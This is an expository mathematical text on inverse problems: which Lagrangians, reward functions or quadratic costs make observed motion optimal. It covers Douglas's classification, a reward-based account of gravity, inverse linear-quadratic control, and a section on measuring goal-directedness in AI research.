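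Measurements of limited accuracy over a finite period cannot distinguish ε = 0 from a small enough positive ε, so an observer could never establish from trajectories alone that this system has no Lagrangian. Pushing the body would be more informative. If ε = 0.01, adding fx to the Lagrangian to represent a force f along x gives ẍ = −ẏ + 100f, whereas adding fy for the same force along y gives ÿ = εẋ − y + f. The Lagrangian therefore predicts that a force adds a hundred times as much acceleration along x as it would along y.

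### First-order form

The original pair does have a variational principle if the observer treats the velocities as separate variables. Write z for the velocity of x and w for the velocity of y. The law becomes four first-order equations: ẋ = z, ẏ = w, ż = −w and ẇ = −y. In 1981 Hojman and Urrutia constructed Lagrangians for systems that have none in second-order form, and *Quantization of soluble classical constrained systems* (2014) gives one for this pair:

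L = (y + z)ẋ + wż + ½(w² − 2yz − z²)

Varying y gives ẋ = z, and varying w gives ż = −w. Varying x gives ẏ + ż = 0, so ẏ = w. Varying z then gives ẇ = −y.

This Lagrangian is not regular, because it is linear in the velocities, so all its second derivatives with respect to them are zero. It also requires a wider set of comparison paths, including paths on which z is not the velocity of x. Eliminating the extra variables by setting z = ẋ and w = ẏ gives ½ẋ² + ½ẏ² + ẏẍ, which contains an acceleration. The Euler–Lagrange equations of that expression also allow x = 0, y = t, which violates ẍ = −ẏ.

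*Dynamics determines geometry* (2012) states that a first-order description of this kind is always available, though it does not always lead back to a second-order Lagrangian. The reason is short. The trajectories of a two-coordinate system have four independent constants of the motion c₁, …, c₄, at least locally, and each can depend on time, position and velocity. The action of

L = c₁ċ₂ + c₃ċ₄

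is stationary only when all four are constant, which means only on the actual trajectories. Any other set of four independent constants will do as well. In first-order form, then, every such law has a Lagrangian, and none has a unique one.

### Douglas's classification

In the worked example, the symmetry of gΦ gave one equation for g, and differentiating that equation along the motion gave another. Douglas based his classification of all two-coordinate systems on this procedure. About a decade earlier, D. R. Davis had reduced the problem to the same differential equations but could not determine in general whether they had solutions.

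Farré Puiggalí and Mestdag (2018), in their *Inverse problem of the calculus of variations and the stabilization of controlled Lagrangian systems*, restate the four cases in terms of Φ and its derivative along the motion,

∇Φ = dΦ/dt + NΦ − ΦN

If gΦ is symmetric along every trajectory, then g∇Φ and g∇²Φ must be symmetric too. For two coordinates, each condition is one linear equation in g₁₁, g₁₂ and g₂₂, and the cases differ in how many of these equations are independent.

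| Case | Independent equations | Lagrangians |
|---|---|---|
| I | None: Φ is a multiple of the identity matrix | Always exist, with two arbitrary functions of three variables and two of two variables |
| II | One | Depends on the subcase |
| III | Two | At most one, apart from scale and total derivatives |
| IV | Three | None, because the only solution is g = 0 |

Two independent equations determine g up to a factor, which is why any Lagrangian in Case III is nearly unique. In Douglas's subcase IIIb, the matrix g that they determine is not invertible, so there is no Lagrangian. The pair ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y is an example of this subcase. Douglas's example y″ = y² + z², z″ = y belongs to Case IV.

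Case II has the widest range of outcomes. If Φ has two different eigenvalues and the problem separates into one part for each, a Lagrangian always exists and involves two arbitrary functions of two variables. If only one part separates, there are three possibilities: a Lagrangian with one arbitrary function of two variables and another of one variable, a Lagrangian with a single arbitrary function of two variables, or no Lagrangian.

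Farré Puiggalí and Mestdag apply the classification to machines such as an inverted pendulum on a cart, whose upright position is unstable without control. They choose the control force so that the controlled system falls into a case with a Lagrangian, then use the energy of that Lagrangian to test whether the upright position has become stable. Being able to choose among Lagrangians helps the engineer here, because the aim is to prove stability rather than to discover a true objective.

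Progress beyond two coordinates took half a century. In *The Inverse Problem in the Calculus of Variations for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Anderson and Thompson (1992) applied an existing method, exterior differential systems, to the inverse problem. The method translates the Helmholtz conditions into geometry, eliminates in stages the matrices that cannot satisfy them, and counts the arbitrary functions that remain. They used it to extend Case I to any number of coordinates. With n coordinates, the multiplier in this case involves n arbitrary functions of n + 1 variables each. Later work covered systems that separate completely, for which the multiplier involves n arbitrary functions of two variables each.

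The 2016 classification by Do and Prince sorts systems by whether Φ is diagonalisable, then by whether its eigenvalues are distinct, and then by how many of the corresponding parts separate from the rest. If the eigenvalues are real and distinct and q parts do not separate, at most q rounds of elimination determine whether any invertible g remains possible. A typical diagonalisable Φ has distinct eigenvalues and no separable parts, which restricts the possible Lagrangians most. Do and Prince still found it remarkable how many of the cases contain systems with Lagrangians.

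### Two oscillators

The two-dimensional oscillator with equal frequencies has far more Lagrangians than a typical system. With unit mass and unit frequency, it obeys

ẍ = −x, ÿ = −y

Here N is zero and Φ is the identity matrix, so gΦ is symmetric whenever g is. Every constant, invertible and symmetric g therefore meets all four conditions. *From the Equations of Motion to the Canonical Commutation Relations* (2010) gives the corresponding result in three dimensions. The choice g₁₁ = g₂₂ = 0, g₁₂ = 1 leads to L = ẋẏ − xy, which *Ambiguity appearing on the Hamiltonian formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016) obtains from the conserved quantity ẋẏ + xy. The standard Lagrangian and this one have the same trajectories but differ in almost everything else:

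| | ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½(x² + y²) | ẋẏ − xy |
|---|---|---|
| Equation from varying x | ẍ + x = 0 | ÿ + y = 0 |
| Conserved because the law does not change with time | ½(ẋ² + ẏ² + x² + y²) | ẋẏ + xy |
| Symmetry that makes xẏ − yẋ constant | Rotation | Stretching x while shrinking y by the same factor |
| Effect of adding fx to L | ẍ = −x + f | ÿ = −y + f |

A symmetry of the motion does not determine the corresponding conserved quantity without a Lagrangian. Both Lagrangians are unchanged by a shift in time, but Noether's theorem gives the ordinary energy for the standard one and ẋẏ + xy for the other. Both also give the angular momentum xẏ − yẋ as a conserved quantity, but from different symmetries.

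The last row of the table shows a difference that an experimenter could test. With ẋẏ − xy, a push along x accelerates the body along y. Requiring positive kinetic energy would rule out this Lagrangian, because ẋẏ can be negative, but it wouldn't determine g. The matrix with g₁₁ = g₂₂ = 2 and g₁₂ = 1 gives positive kinetic energy, and a unit push along x then changes the acceleration by ⅔ along x and by −⅓ along y. If the observer also requires the Lagrangian to stay the same under any rotation, the only constant matrices left are multiples of the identity.

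With unequal frequencies, Φ has the diagonal entries ω₁² and ω₂². The symmetry of gΦ now gives (ω₁² − ω₂²)g₁₂ = 0, so g must be diagonal. The constant multipliers lead to

L = ½a(ẋ² − ω₁²x²) + ½b(ẏ² − ω₂²y²)

where a and b can be any non-zero numbers, even of opposite signs. Each oscillation is stationary on its own account, so nothing in the free motion fixes the weight of one against the other. The observer can also replace a by any non-zero constant of the motion of the x oscillator, and b by one of the y oscillator. This is a product structure, which also matters for the quadratic costs of linear control.

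In quantum mechanics, the choice of Lagrangian can matter even when no extra force is applied. *A continuum of Hamiltonian structures for the two-dimensional isotropic harmonic oscillator* describes a continuous range of formulations of the equal-frequency oscillator and notes that such alternatives lead to different quantum theories. In what Prince and colleagues call perhaps the most notorious case, Henneaux and Shepley considered an electron attracted to a nucleus and added γJ/r² to the usual Lagrangian. Here γ is a positive constant, r is the electron's distance from the nucleus, and J is the magnitude of the cross product of its position and velocity.

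The quantity J/r² is the rate at which the line from the nucleus to the electron turns. Its integral over time is the length of the arc that the line's direction traces on a unit sphere. A classical orbit lies in a plane through the nucleus, so the direction traces part of a great circle, and great circles make arc length stationary. The added term therefore does not change the classical orbits. However, the quantum theory that includes this term predicts that hydrogen lacks its usual degeneracy, in which several states share the same energy.

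### Equations with a nearly unique Lagrangian

An observer who records less can sometimes end up with fewer candidate objectives. Take two oscillators with ω₁² = 1 and ω₂² = 4, and suppose that the observer sees only the sum of their positions, s = x + y. With primes now for time derivatives, the sum obeys

s⁗ + 5s″ + 4s = 0

and one Lagrangian for it is L = ½s″² − (5/2)s′² + 2s². Fels's theorem on scalar fourth-order equations makes this the only one that depends on t, s, s′ and s″, apart from a constant factor and a total derivative. Yet with both coordinates in view, the weights a and b were free.

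The reason lies in the restriction on L. Its multiplier is g = ∂²L/∂s″², and the leading terms of the Euler–Lagrange equation are

g s⁗ + (∂g/∂s″)(s‴)² + 2(∂g/∂t + s′∂g/∂s + s″∂g/∂s′)s‴

Comparing these terms with g(s⁗ − F) fixes the proportional rate at which g changes with each of its arguments. If two multipliers fit the same equation, their ratio cannot depend on s″, and therefore cannot depend on s′, s or t either, so it is constant. The alternative Lagrangians for the pair of oscillators do not contradict this, because they contain the separate velocities x′ and y′. Since x = (4s + s″)/3, writing x′ in terms of the sum s requires s‴, which L may not contain.

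The same comparison shows that if an equation has no s‴ term, the case Nucci and Arthurs studied, any multiplier it has is constant. *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for systems of second-order* reports that Juráš found similar solutions for sixth- and eighth-order equations, though the conditions for existence become increasingly complicated. Chan proposes an answer for every even order from four upwards.

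For partial differential equations, a slight alteration can change the number of Lagrangians. Matt Biesecker, who wrote the 2009 paper on second-order systems, worked through three pairs of equations for two functions u and v of x and y, with subscripts for partial derivatives:

| Equations | Independent Lagrangians |
|---|---|
| u_xy = v, v_xy = u | Two |
| u_xy = v, v_xy = xu | One |
| u_xy = v, v_xy = u_x | None |

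The multiplier for the first pair contains two free constants. The factor x in the second pair removes one of them, because otherwise one constant entry of the matrix would have to equal x times another. The remaining Lagrangian is unique up to scale and the addition of a total derivative.

Physicists more often get uniqueness by restricting the form of the Lagrangian, as Prince and colleagues do for the free particle in three dimensions. Their Lagrangian includes a magnetic-type term M·ẋ, where M is a vector that depends on position. Because the particle moves in a straight line in every direction, the corresponding magnetic field B = curl M must be zero, so the term is a total derivative.

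### Forces hidden by a constraint

This conclusion fails if the observer sees the particle only under a constraint. Prince and colleagues study constraints that restrict velocities without confining the particle to a surface, such as

ż = −xẏ

(Their introduction prints the constraint without the minus sign, but their example needs it, and they include it later in the paper.) To keep the particle on such a path, the constraint exerts a reaction force. The Lagrange–d'Alembert principle, the usual rule for these systems, gives this force no x component, a component λ along z and a component λx along y. For an otherwise free particle of unit mass,

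ẍ = 0, ÿ = λx, z̈ = λ

Together, the last two equations give ÿ = xz̈. Differentiating the constraint gives z̈ = −ẋẏ − xÿ, and eliminating z̈ leaves

ÿ = −xẋẏ/(1 + x²)

Now add the term (xy + z)ẋ to the Lagrangian. Without the constraint, it produces a real force:

ẍ = −xẏ − ż, ÿ = xẋ, z̈ = ẋ

Under the constraint, the force along x vanishes because ż = −xẏ. The other two equations become ÿ = xẋ + λx and z̈ = ẋ + λ, which again combine to give ÿ = xz̈. The constrained motion is therefore the same as before, and only λ changes, falling by ẋ to compensate for the added force. An observer who records only positions would not detect the difference, though one who could measure the reaction force would.

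There are many other such forces, because under the constraint B only has to satisfy B_z + xB_y = 0, which leaves B_x arbitrary. Without the constraint, all three components of B would have to be zero. The ambiguity is greater still if the observer doesn't restrict the form of L. For instance, adding any multiple of (ż + xẏ)² to L doesn't change the constrained motion, because this expression and its first derivatives are zero whenever the constraint holds.

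Constraints can also distinguish Lagrangians that agree on free motion. An unconstrained particle still moves in straight lines if we double the weight of the ż² term in the free particle's Lagrangian. If m is the weight of ż² relative to ẏ² (1 for the standard Lagrangian and 2 for the altered one), then ẏ√(1 + mx²) stays constant under the constraint ż = −xẏ. If ẏ = 1 at x = 0, it falls to 0.45 at x = 2 under the standard Lagrangian and to 0.33 under the altered one.

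Prince and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "highly undesirable", at least where someone can switch the constraint on or off, so for their existence results they admit only Lagrangians with the natural kinetic energy. This restriction rules out some constrained laws. In three dimensions, a constraint can be linear in the velocities without confining the particle to a surface. If the Lagrangian also meets a further technical condition, the accelerations under such a constraint can be at most quadratic in the velocities, so a law with a cubic term would have no Lagrangian of this type.

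In their example, an upright disc rolls on a flat surface without slipping. It rolls at a constant speed and turns at a constant rate, whatever its mass and moments of inertia. The Lagrangians they find for this motion can give the energies of travel, rolling and turning any three non-zero weights. An observer could not tell a solid disc from a hoop by the path and rotation alone.

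## Newtonian gravity described as reward maximisation

The objectives considered so far for mechanical systems have all been Lagrangians. Moreno-Bote (2026), in *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, instead treated moving particles like agents and inferred a reward function from Newton's law. He interprets this reward as favouring high relative speed and nearly circular orbits. However, the same calculation works for any force that depends only on position, and part of the resulting reward can be chosen freely.

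### The least cost principle

Moreno-Bote's objective is a cost that accumulates over all future time:

C = ∫₀^∞ e^{−γt} [ Σ ½mᵢ|ẍᵢ|² − R(x, ẋ) ] dt

The first term penalises each particle's acceleration, and R is a reward that depends on positions and velocities. In this section γ is a discount rate, so a larger γ gives the future less weight. Given the starting positions and velocities, the least cost principle selects the accelerations that minimise C.

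With R = 0, the penalty is smallest when the particles never accelerate, so they move in straight lines at constant speed. Moreno-Bote notes that penalising any other power of the acceleration would give the same lines. He derives the square from symmetry requirements. The penalty must be the same at all times and in all directions, and must add up over particles in proportion to their masses. When forces between the particles switch on, the resulting change in the penalty must also be the same in every uniformly accelerating frame. These requirements are reasonable, but the theorist assumes them rather than deriving them from the trajectories.

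### From the force to the reward

Take one particle of unit mass with position x, velocity v and acceleration F(x), and let C*(x, v) be the lowest cost attainable from a given state. According to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, C* equals the cost of the next instant plus the discounted lowest cost from the state that follows. It is the continuous-time version of the rule that gave the action values in the two-state example, and here it reads

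γC* = min over a of [ ½a² − R + v ∂C*/∂x + a ∂C*/∂v ]

The bracket is smallest at a = −∂C*/∂v. Since the observed acceleration is F(x), it follows that ∂C*/∂v = −F(x), and integrating gives

C* = −F(x)v + B(x)

where B is any function of position. Substituting this into the equation gives the reward:

R = −F′v² − ½F² + γFv + vB′ − γB

An engineer who knows R and wants the best acceleration must solve a difficult equation for C*. In the inverse problem the acceleration is known, so the observer only needs to integrate once and differentiate.

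For gravity, Moreno-Bote sets B = 0 and drops the term proportional to γ. Take two particles a distance r apart that attract each other with force F = Gm₁m₂/r². Let u be their relative velocity, with a component u_r along the line between them and u_t across it. The reward is then

R = (Gm₁m₂/r³)(|u|² − 3u_r²) − ½F²(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Moreno-Bote interprets the |u|² term as a reward for relative motion and the −3u_r² term as a penalty for departing from circular motion, both strongest at short distances. The last term penalises strong forces.

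Since |u|² = u_r² + u_t², the first two terms partly cancel, leaving a multiple of u_t² − 2u_r². Higher speed therefore raises the reward only if the particles move at an angle of more than about 55° to the line between them. If they head straight for each other, higher speed lowers the reward. For two electric charges of the same sign, the signs of these terms reverse, so faster motion along the line raises the reward, whether the charges approach or separate.

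Moreno-Bote also simulated three particles under forces proportional to 1/r^{2+ε} and found that the cost was lowest at ε = 0, the Newtonian case. This result checks the algebra but is not evidence about gravity, because he had derived the reward from the inverse-square law. If he had derived it from an inverse-cube law, the minimum would have been at ε = 1.

### The free function B

For a unit mass on a spring, F = −x and the reward is

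R = v² − ½x² − γxv + vB′ − γB

With B = 0, it appears to favour speed and penalise distance from the centre. Other choices of B change that description:

| B | R | Effect of position alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v² − ½x² − γxv | Distance from the centre penalised |
| −x²/(2γ) | v² − (γ + 1/γ)xv | None |
| −3x²/(2γ) | v² + x² − (γ + 3/γ)xv | Distance from the centre rewarded |

All three rewards lead to the same motion, ẍ = −x. The two terms containing B sum to e^{γt} d(e^{−γt}B)/dt, so they add only −B(x₀) to the total discounted reward, where x₀ is the starting position. They are the continuous-time form of potential shaping and correspond to a total-derivative term in a Lagrangian. B cannot depend on velocity, because its time derivative would then contain the acceleration, and R may not depend on acceleration.

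No choice of B removes the v² term, so Moreno-Bote regards only the terms quadratic in velocity as fundamental. He adds that B can supply an arbitrary function of position and an arbitrary term linear in velocity. But the observer cannot choose these independently, because both come from the same function. For example, removing the penalty −½x² introduces the term −xv/γ, which grows without bound as γ approaches zero. Moreno-Bote uses this same limit to justify dropping the other term in γ.

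Even the v² term depends on the assumed penalty on acceleration. If the penalty is ¼a⁴ instead of ½a², the same steps with B = 0 give R = 3x²v² − ¾x⁴ − γx³v. The motion is still ẍ = −x, but the reward at the centre no longer depends on speed.

### The condition at infinite time

To prove that the observed motion is optimal, Moreno-Bote integrates the cost by parts. For one unit mass with B = 0, the result is

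C = −F(x₀)v₀ + ∫₀^∞ e^{−γt} ½(ẍ − F)² dt

The first term depends only on the starting state. The integral is the discounted squared departure from the force law, so it is zero if the particle obeys the law and positive otherwise. Minimising the cost therefore means departing from Newton's law as little as possible.

The integration by parts also produces a term e^{−γt}vF at infinite time. Moreno-Bote assumes vF stays bounded, so this term vanishes. When B is not zero, e^{−γt}B must vanish too.

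The result can fail without this condition. For the spring with γ = 1 and B = 2x², R = v² + 3xv − (5/2)x². On the oscillating motion from x = 1 and v = 1, the discounted integral of ½ẍ² − R, which is to be minimised, is 3. On the runaway path x = eᵗ, ½ẍ² − R equals −e^{2t}, or −eᵗ after discounting, so the integral falls without limit. With this B, oscillation is optimal only if the observer excludes paths that grow this fast.

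### Least action and least cost

The spring's motion makes the action stationary among paths with the same endpoints, and it also minimises Moreno-Bote's cost among paths with the same initial position and velocity. As with the straight line, the trajectories do not determine even the kind of objective.

The least cost principle fails Douglas's test because some of its extremals are not observed motions. The cost contains the acceleration, so its Euler–Lagrange equation is fourth-order. For the spring, the solutions of this equation also include motions that satisfy ẍ + x = e^{γt} cos t. These motions make the cost stationary if the final position and velocity are fixed, but not if the particle is free to end anywhere.

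The two principles also apply to different laws. Douglas's pair y″ = y² + z², z″ = y has no Lagrangian, but its forces depend only on position, so the formula gives a reward. (Most solutions reach infinity in a finite time, so the cost must be calculated over a shorter period and include a term for the final state.) For forces that depend on velocity, Moreno-Bote's method requires a single function C* whose velocity derivatives give the force. No such function exists for a magnetic force. It would require the force along x to change with the velocity along y at the same rate as the force along y changes with the velocity along x, but in a magnetic field these rates have opposite signs. A charged particle in a magnetic field therefore has no reward of this form, although it does have a Lagrangian.

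A constant push f on the spring shows that the two objectives also differ in their predictions. Adding fx to the standard Lagrangian gives ẍ = −x + f, as for a real spring. A particle that maximised the inferred reward would instead counteract the push:

- If it pays for its total acceleration, as in Moreno-Bote's formula, it cancels the push completely.
- If it pays only for the acceleration it produces itself, it cancels a fraction 1/(1 + γ²) of the push, which is half for γ = 1.

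B affects neither prediction as long as the condition at infinite time holds. To reproduce the real spring, a physicist would have to recalculate the reward from the new force, which changes −½x² to −½(x − f)². The reward then restates the force law and can't be used to predict independently what happens under a new force.

### Why a fitted objective does not show purpose

Moreno-Bote asks what the universe optimises if it has an intelligent design. He suggests that relative motion and near-circular orbits are ingredients of an "interesting" universe. But the formula gives a reward for every position-dependent force, even an invented one, so the existence of a reward is not evidence that gravity serves a purpose.

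AI safety researchers have made a similar argument about utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome or course of events. An observer can assign 1 to whatever a given system does and 0 to everything else. A rock then perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards lying still, and a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises one that rewards those exact twitches. One reply is that attributing a goal to a system is informative only if the goal describes the system's behaviour more briefly, or predicts it more efficiently, than a mechanical description would.

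Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this reply into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, assuming it usually takes the best action to achieve that goal. Starting from equal odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that observed behaviour comes from an agent. In one version, each description's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. They tested the approach on an object moving among coloured balloons on a grid. Heading for one of the balloons counted as a goal, and following the walls counted as a mechanical rule. Some paths were better described as an agent's and others as a device's.

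One of their informal examples is a falling stone. They point out that the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. Moreno-Bote's method can fill this gap. For a stone at height x under constant gravity g, choosing B = γgx gives the reward −γ²gx, apart from a constant. A stone that is rewarded for being low and penalised for accelerating follows exactly the right parabola. This simple goal predicts the path perfectly, but the observer must first know g to set the size of the reward and then solve a control problem to recover ẍ = −g, so the mechanical description is still shorter.

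Predictive accuracy alone would not distinguish the stone from an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does. A stone or a spring would also score close to the maximum on a discretised version of its reward, because the comparison is with random guessing rather than with a law of physics.

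MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a utility function can overfit any behaviour. They therefore consider only goals defined over variables other than the system's own actions, and mention a complexity penalty as an alternative. The restriction on variables would exclude Moreno-Bote's penalty on acceleration, but not the reward R. A complexity penalty addresses the problem more directly, since the reward for gravity contains both the force and its derivatives.

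Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and argue that it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives this mouse zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze. They also ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of eating cheese from a more specific one, such as eating this particular piece.

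Orseau and colleagues partly accept this criticism, since they call their probability subjective and allow it to depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats a precise mathematical definition of a system's goal as work still to be done. The case of gravity can be decided without that definition, because an observer who derives the reward from the force law already has a complete description of the motion that is shorter than the reward description.

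## Linear feedback control and its quadratic cost

Gravity has no designer's notes against which to check an inferred reward, but many automatic controllers do have an objective that someone wrote down. An engineer chooses a cost and computes the control law that minimises it, and an observer can ask whether the law reveals the cost. The usual setting is the linear-quadratic regulator. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and velocities relative to their targets, and the control u is a list of m numbers that the controller chooses. The state obeys

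ẋ = Ax + Bu

and the controller minimises

∫₀^∞ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviating from the target, and R sets the penalty for control effort. In the standard problem, xᵀQx is never negative and uᵀRu is positive unless u = 0. The best control is then a feedback law u = −Kx, where the constant matrix K is the gain.

### Kalman's question

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which costs make a given policy optimal, and solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman asked which linear feedback laws are optimal for some quadratic cost, and which quadratic costs make each law optimal.

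With one state and one control, the answer takes a few lines. Let ẋ = ax + u, let the cost be qx² + ru², and write px² for the lowest cost attainable from x. Without discounting, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is

0 = min over u of [ qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u) ]

The bracket is smallest at u = −(p/r)x, so an observed law u = −kx implies p = rk. Substituting this into the equation gives

q/r = k² − 2ak

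The law therefore determines only the ratio of the two penalties. For a = 1, the state grows like eᵗ if the controller does nothing, and any k above 1 brings it back to zero. The gain k = 3 gives q/r = 3. The gain k = 1.5 also stabilises the system, but it gives q/r = −0.75, so no non-negative state cost explains it. The reason becomes clear from the total effort and total error that each gain produces from x = 1:

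| Gain k | Effort ∫u² dt | Error ∫x² dt | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

A controller with k = 1.5 uses more control effort than one with k = 2 and still leaves a larger error, so it cannot minimise any cost that penalises both effort and error.

Kalman found a test for any number of states, provided there is a single control. Imagine cutting the feedback loop and sending a sine wave of frequency ω into the control input. The feedback law would send back a signal of its own, and the injected signal minus the returned one is the return difference, 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B. Suppose that the law stabilises the system, that the control can steer the state anywhere, and that the law competes only with controls that bring the state to zero. Then it is optimal for some non-negative Q if and only if

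|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

The condition is necessary because optimality implies

|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B|² = 1 + z\*Qz/r

where z = (iωI − A)⁻¹B is the state's response to the sine wave and z\* is its conjugate transpose. The last term is the state cost of that response, which cannot be negative. Conversely, if the left side never falls below 1, the observer can factor the excess and construct a Q from it. In the example with a = 1, the return difference at ω = 0 is |1 − k|, which is 2 for k = 3 and only 0.5 for k = 1.5.

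An experimenter can sometimes apply the test without measuring frequencies. If the experimenter multiplies the gain by g, the loop can become unstable only by passing through a value of g at which K(iωI − A)⁻¹B = −1/g for some ω. The return difference there is 1 − 1/g, which is smaller than 1 in size whenever g is above ½, so an optimal law keeps the system stable at any gain above half its own. With k = 1.5, reducing the gain to 60% gives 0.9 and the state grows without bound, so this law is not optimal.

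A unit mass with ẍ = u and the control law u = −k₁x − k₂ẋ moves like a damped oscillator with stiffness k₁ and friction k₂, and Kalman's condition becomes k₂² ≥ 2k₁. The earlier oscillator, with friction 0.2 and stiffness 1, fails this condition because k₂² is 0.04 and 2k₁ is 2. Its law of motion has infinitely many Lagrangians, but a controller that produced the same motion would not be minimising any cost of the standard kind.

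When the condition holds, the cost is still not unique. With r = 1 and the state cost q₁x² + 2q₁₂xẋ + q₂ẋ², the gains give

q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

but they say nothing about q₁₂, because 2xẋ is the total derivative of x². The observer has two gains and three unknowns. In general K has mn entries, so no amount of data on this law can identify more than mn cost parameters. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, prove the same limit for controllers that replan at every step. For controllers that minimise the average cost per time step, *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for Q to be non-identifiable. In that case, the best an observer can do is to find a Q with the right gain.

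### Costs with a cross term

The gain k = 1.5 is ruled out only if state costs cannot be negative. Zhang and Ringh's *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* allows negative state costs in a discrete-time problem. In our example, the cost u² − 0.75x² makes k = 1.5 optimal among controls that bring the state to zero. If other controls were allowed, the controller could let x grow and collect an unlimited reward, as on the runaway paths in Moreno-Bote's problem.

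Another way to rescue the law is to allow a cross term, a product of state and control. The cost (u + kx)² is zero if the controller follows u = −kx and positive otherwise, so it rationalises any stabilising k. It is also closely related to the cost without a cross term:

(u + kx)² = u² + (k² − 2ak)x² + d(kx²)/dt

For k = 1.5, the non-negative cost (u + 1.5x)² and the cost u² − 0.75x² thus differ only by a total derivative, although the second appears to reward distance from the target. Kalman's condition rules out some stabilising laws only because the standard cost has no cross term and Q is non-negative. If the observer allows cross terms, every stabilising law is optimal for some quadratic cost.

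With several controls, the corresponding cost is (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), which is zero along the law u = −Kx for every positive R. An observer who sees only that law therefore learns nothing about R, which weights the controls relative to one another. To learn about R, the observer needs to see optimal behaviour that departs from the law.

### Canonical costs and product structure

Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem in the Non Autonomous Linear-Quadratic Case*, assume such data. Their observer knows A and B and sees the optimal path between every pair of endpoints, for every starting and finishing time. When a path has to end away from zero, the controller must depart from u = −Kx, and how it departs gives information about R.

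They allow any quadratic cost xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu and call two costs equivalent if all of these paths agree. Each equivalence class contains a canonical cost

(u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx)

where u = −Kx stabilises the system and R has determinant 1, which removes the overall scale. According to *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018), the idea of a canonical form with a cross term goes back to Nori and Frezza in 2004.

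For constant matrices, the theorem assumes that the control can steer the state anywhere, that every nonzero combination of controls has an effect, and that R is positive. A further technical condition rules out optimal paths that oscillate forever without growing or decaying. Under these assumptions, the canonical cost is unique if and only if the problem has no product structure. A problem has a product structure if changes of coordinates for the state and for the controls can split A − BK, B and R into the same two or more independent blocks.

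A problem with a single control always has a unique canonical cost, because every block must have at least one control of its own. Jean and Maslovskaya prove the same theorem for time-varying matrices under somewhat stronger assumptions. For constant matrices, they also show that uniqueness is generic, meaning that for fixed A and B, the collections of optimal paths with a unique canonical cost contain an open and dense subset. An arbitrarily small change can therefore remove a product structure, and a problem in this subset keeps its unique cost under any small enough change.

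One direction of the proof is short. If the problem splits into independent parts, the total cost is the sum of their costs, and each part of an optimal path minimises its own term. So multiplying the terms by different positive numbers doesn't change which paths are optimal.

For the other direction, suppose that two canonical costs have the same optimal paths. The constant case shows the main steps:

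1. Every optimal path is a sum of one component that decays under a matrix A₊ and one that grows under a matrix A₋. The paths determine both matrices. Since A₊ = A − BK, the two costs have the same K and can differ only in their control penalties, R and R̃.
2. Along each path, the optimal control is u = −Kx + R⁻¹Bᵀp. The vector p, called the costate, measures how the cost responds to a small displacement of the state. The second cost has its own costate p̃ on the same path, and the controls agree, so R⁻¹Bᵀp = R̃⁻¹Bᵀp̃.
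3. Differentiating this equation repeatedly and using the assumption that the control can steer the state anywhere gives p̃ = Dp, where D is one fixed invertible matrix. It follows that Dᵀ commutes with A₊ and that DᵀB = BR⁻¹R̃.
4. If R̃ differs from R, the matrix R⁻¹R̃ has at least two different eigenvalues, because both determinants are 1. The eigenspaces of Dᵀ then divide the state into parts that A₊ keeps separate. The eigenvectors of R⁻¹R̃ divide the controls in the same way, and each group of controls acts on only one part of the state. This is a product structure.

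### Two concerns that never compete

A controller that heats two rooms with separate heaters gives a simple example. Let x and y be the differences between the rooms' temperatures and their targets, and let u and v be the adjustments to the heaters. Extra heat leaks out of the first room and stays in the second:

ẋ = −x + u, ẏ = v

Suppose that the controller minimises the integral of

α(3x² + u²) + β(y² + v²)

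where α and β are positive weights. The formula for one state gives the laws u = −x and v = −y, whatever the weights. The same holds for the cheapest paths between any endpoints. The canonical costs are α(u + x)² + β(v + y)², and even after the normalisation αβ = 1 the ratio β/α can be any positive number. The weights of two mechanical oscillators with unequal frequencies were free for the same reason. If both rooms returned to their targets at the same rate, the observer could not even rule out costs that mix u and v.

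Someone who watched this controller for years would learn how it trades off comfort against effort within each room, but not how it weighs one room against the other, because the two rooms never compete. In a problem with this product structure, behaviour does not reveal the relative importance of the separate concerns.

The missing ratio matters as soon as the rooms have to share a heater. Let a single control w replace both u and v, so that ẋ = −x + w and ẏ = w, and let the effort cost be (α + β)w². The last column gives the best response when the first room is one degree too warm and the second is one degree too cold:

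| Weights α : β | Best law for the shared heater | w at x = 1, y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | w = −0.71x − 0.41y | −0.30 |
| 1 : 1 | w = −0.39x − 0.71y | 0.31 |
| 1 : 5 | w = −0.13x − 0.91y | 0.79 |

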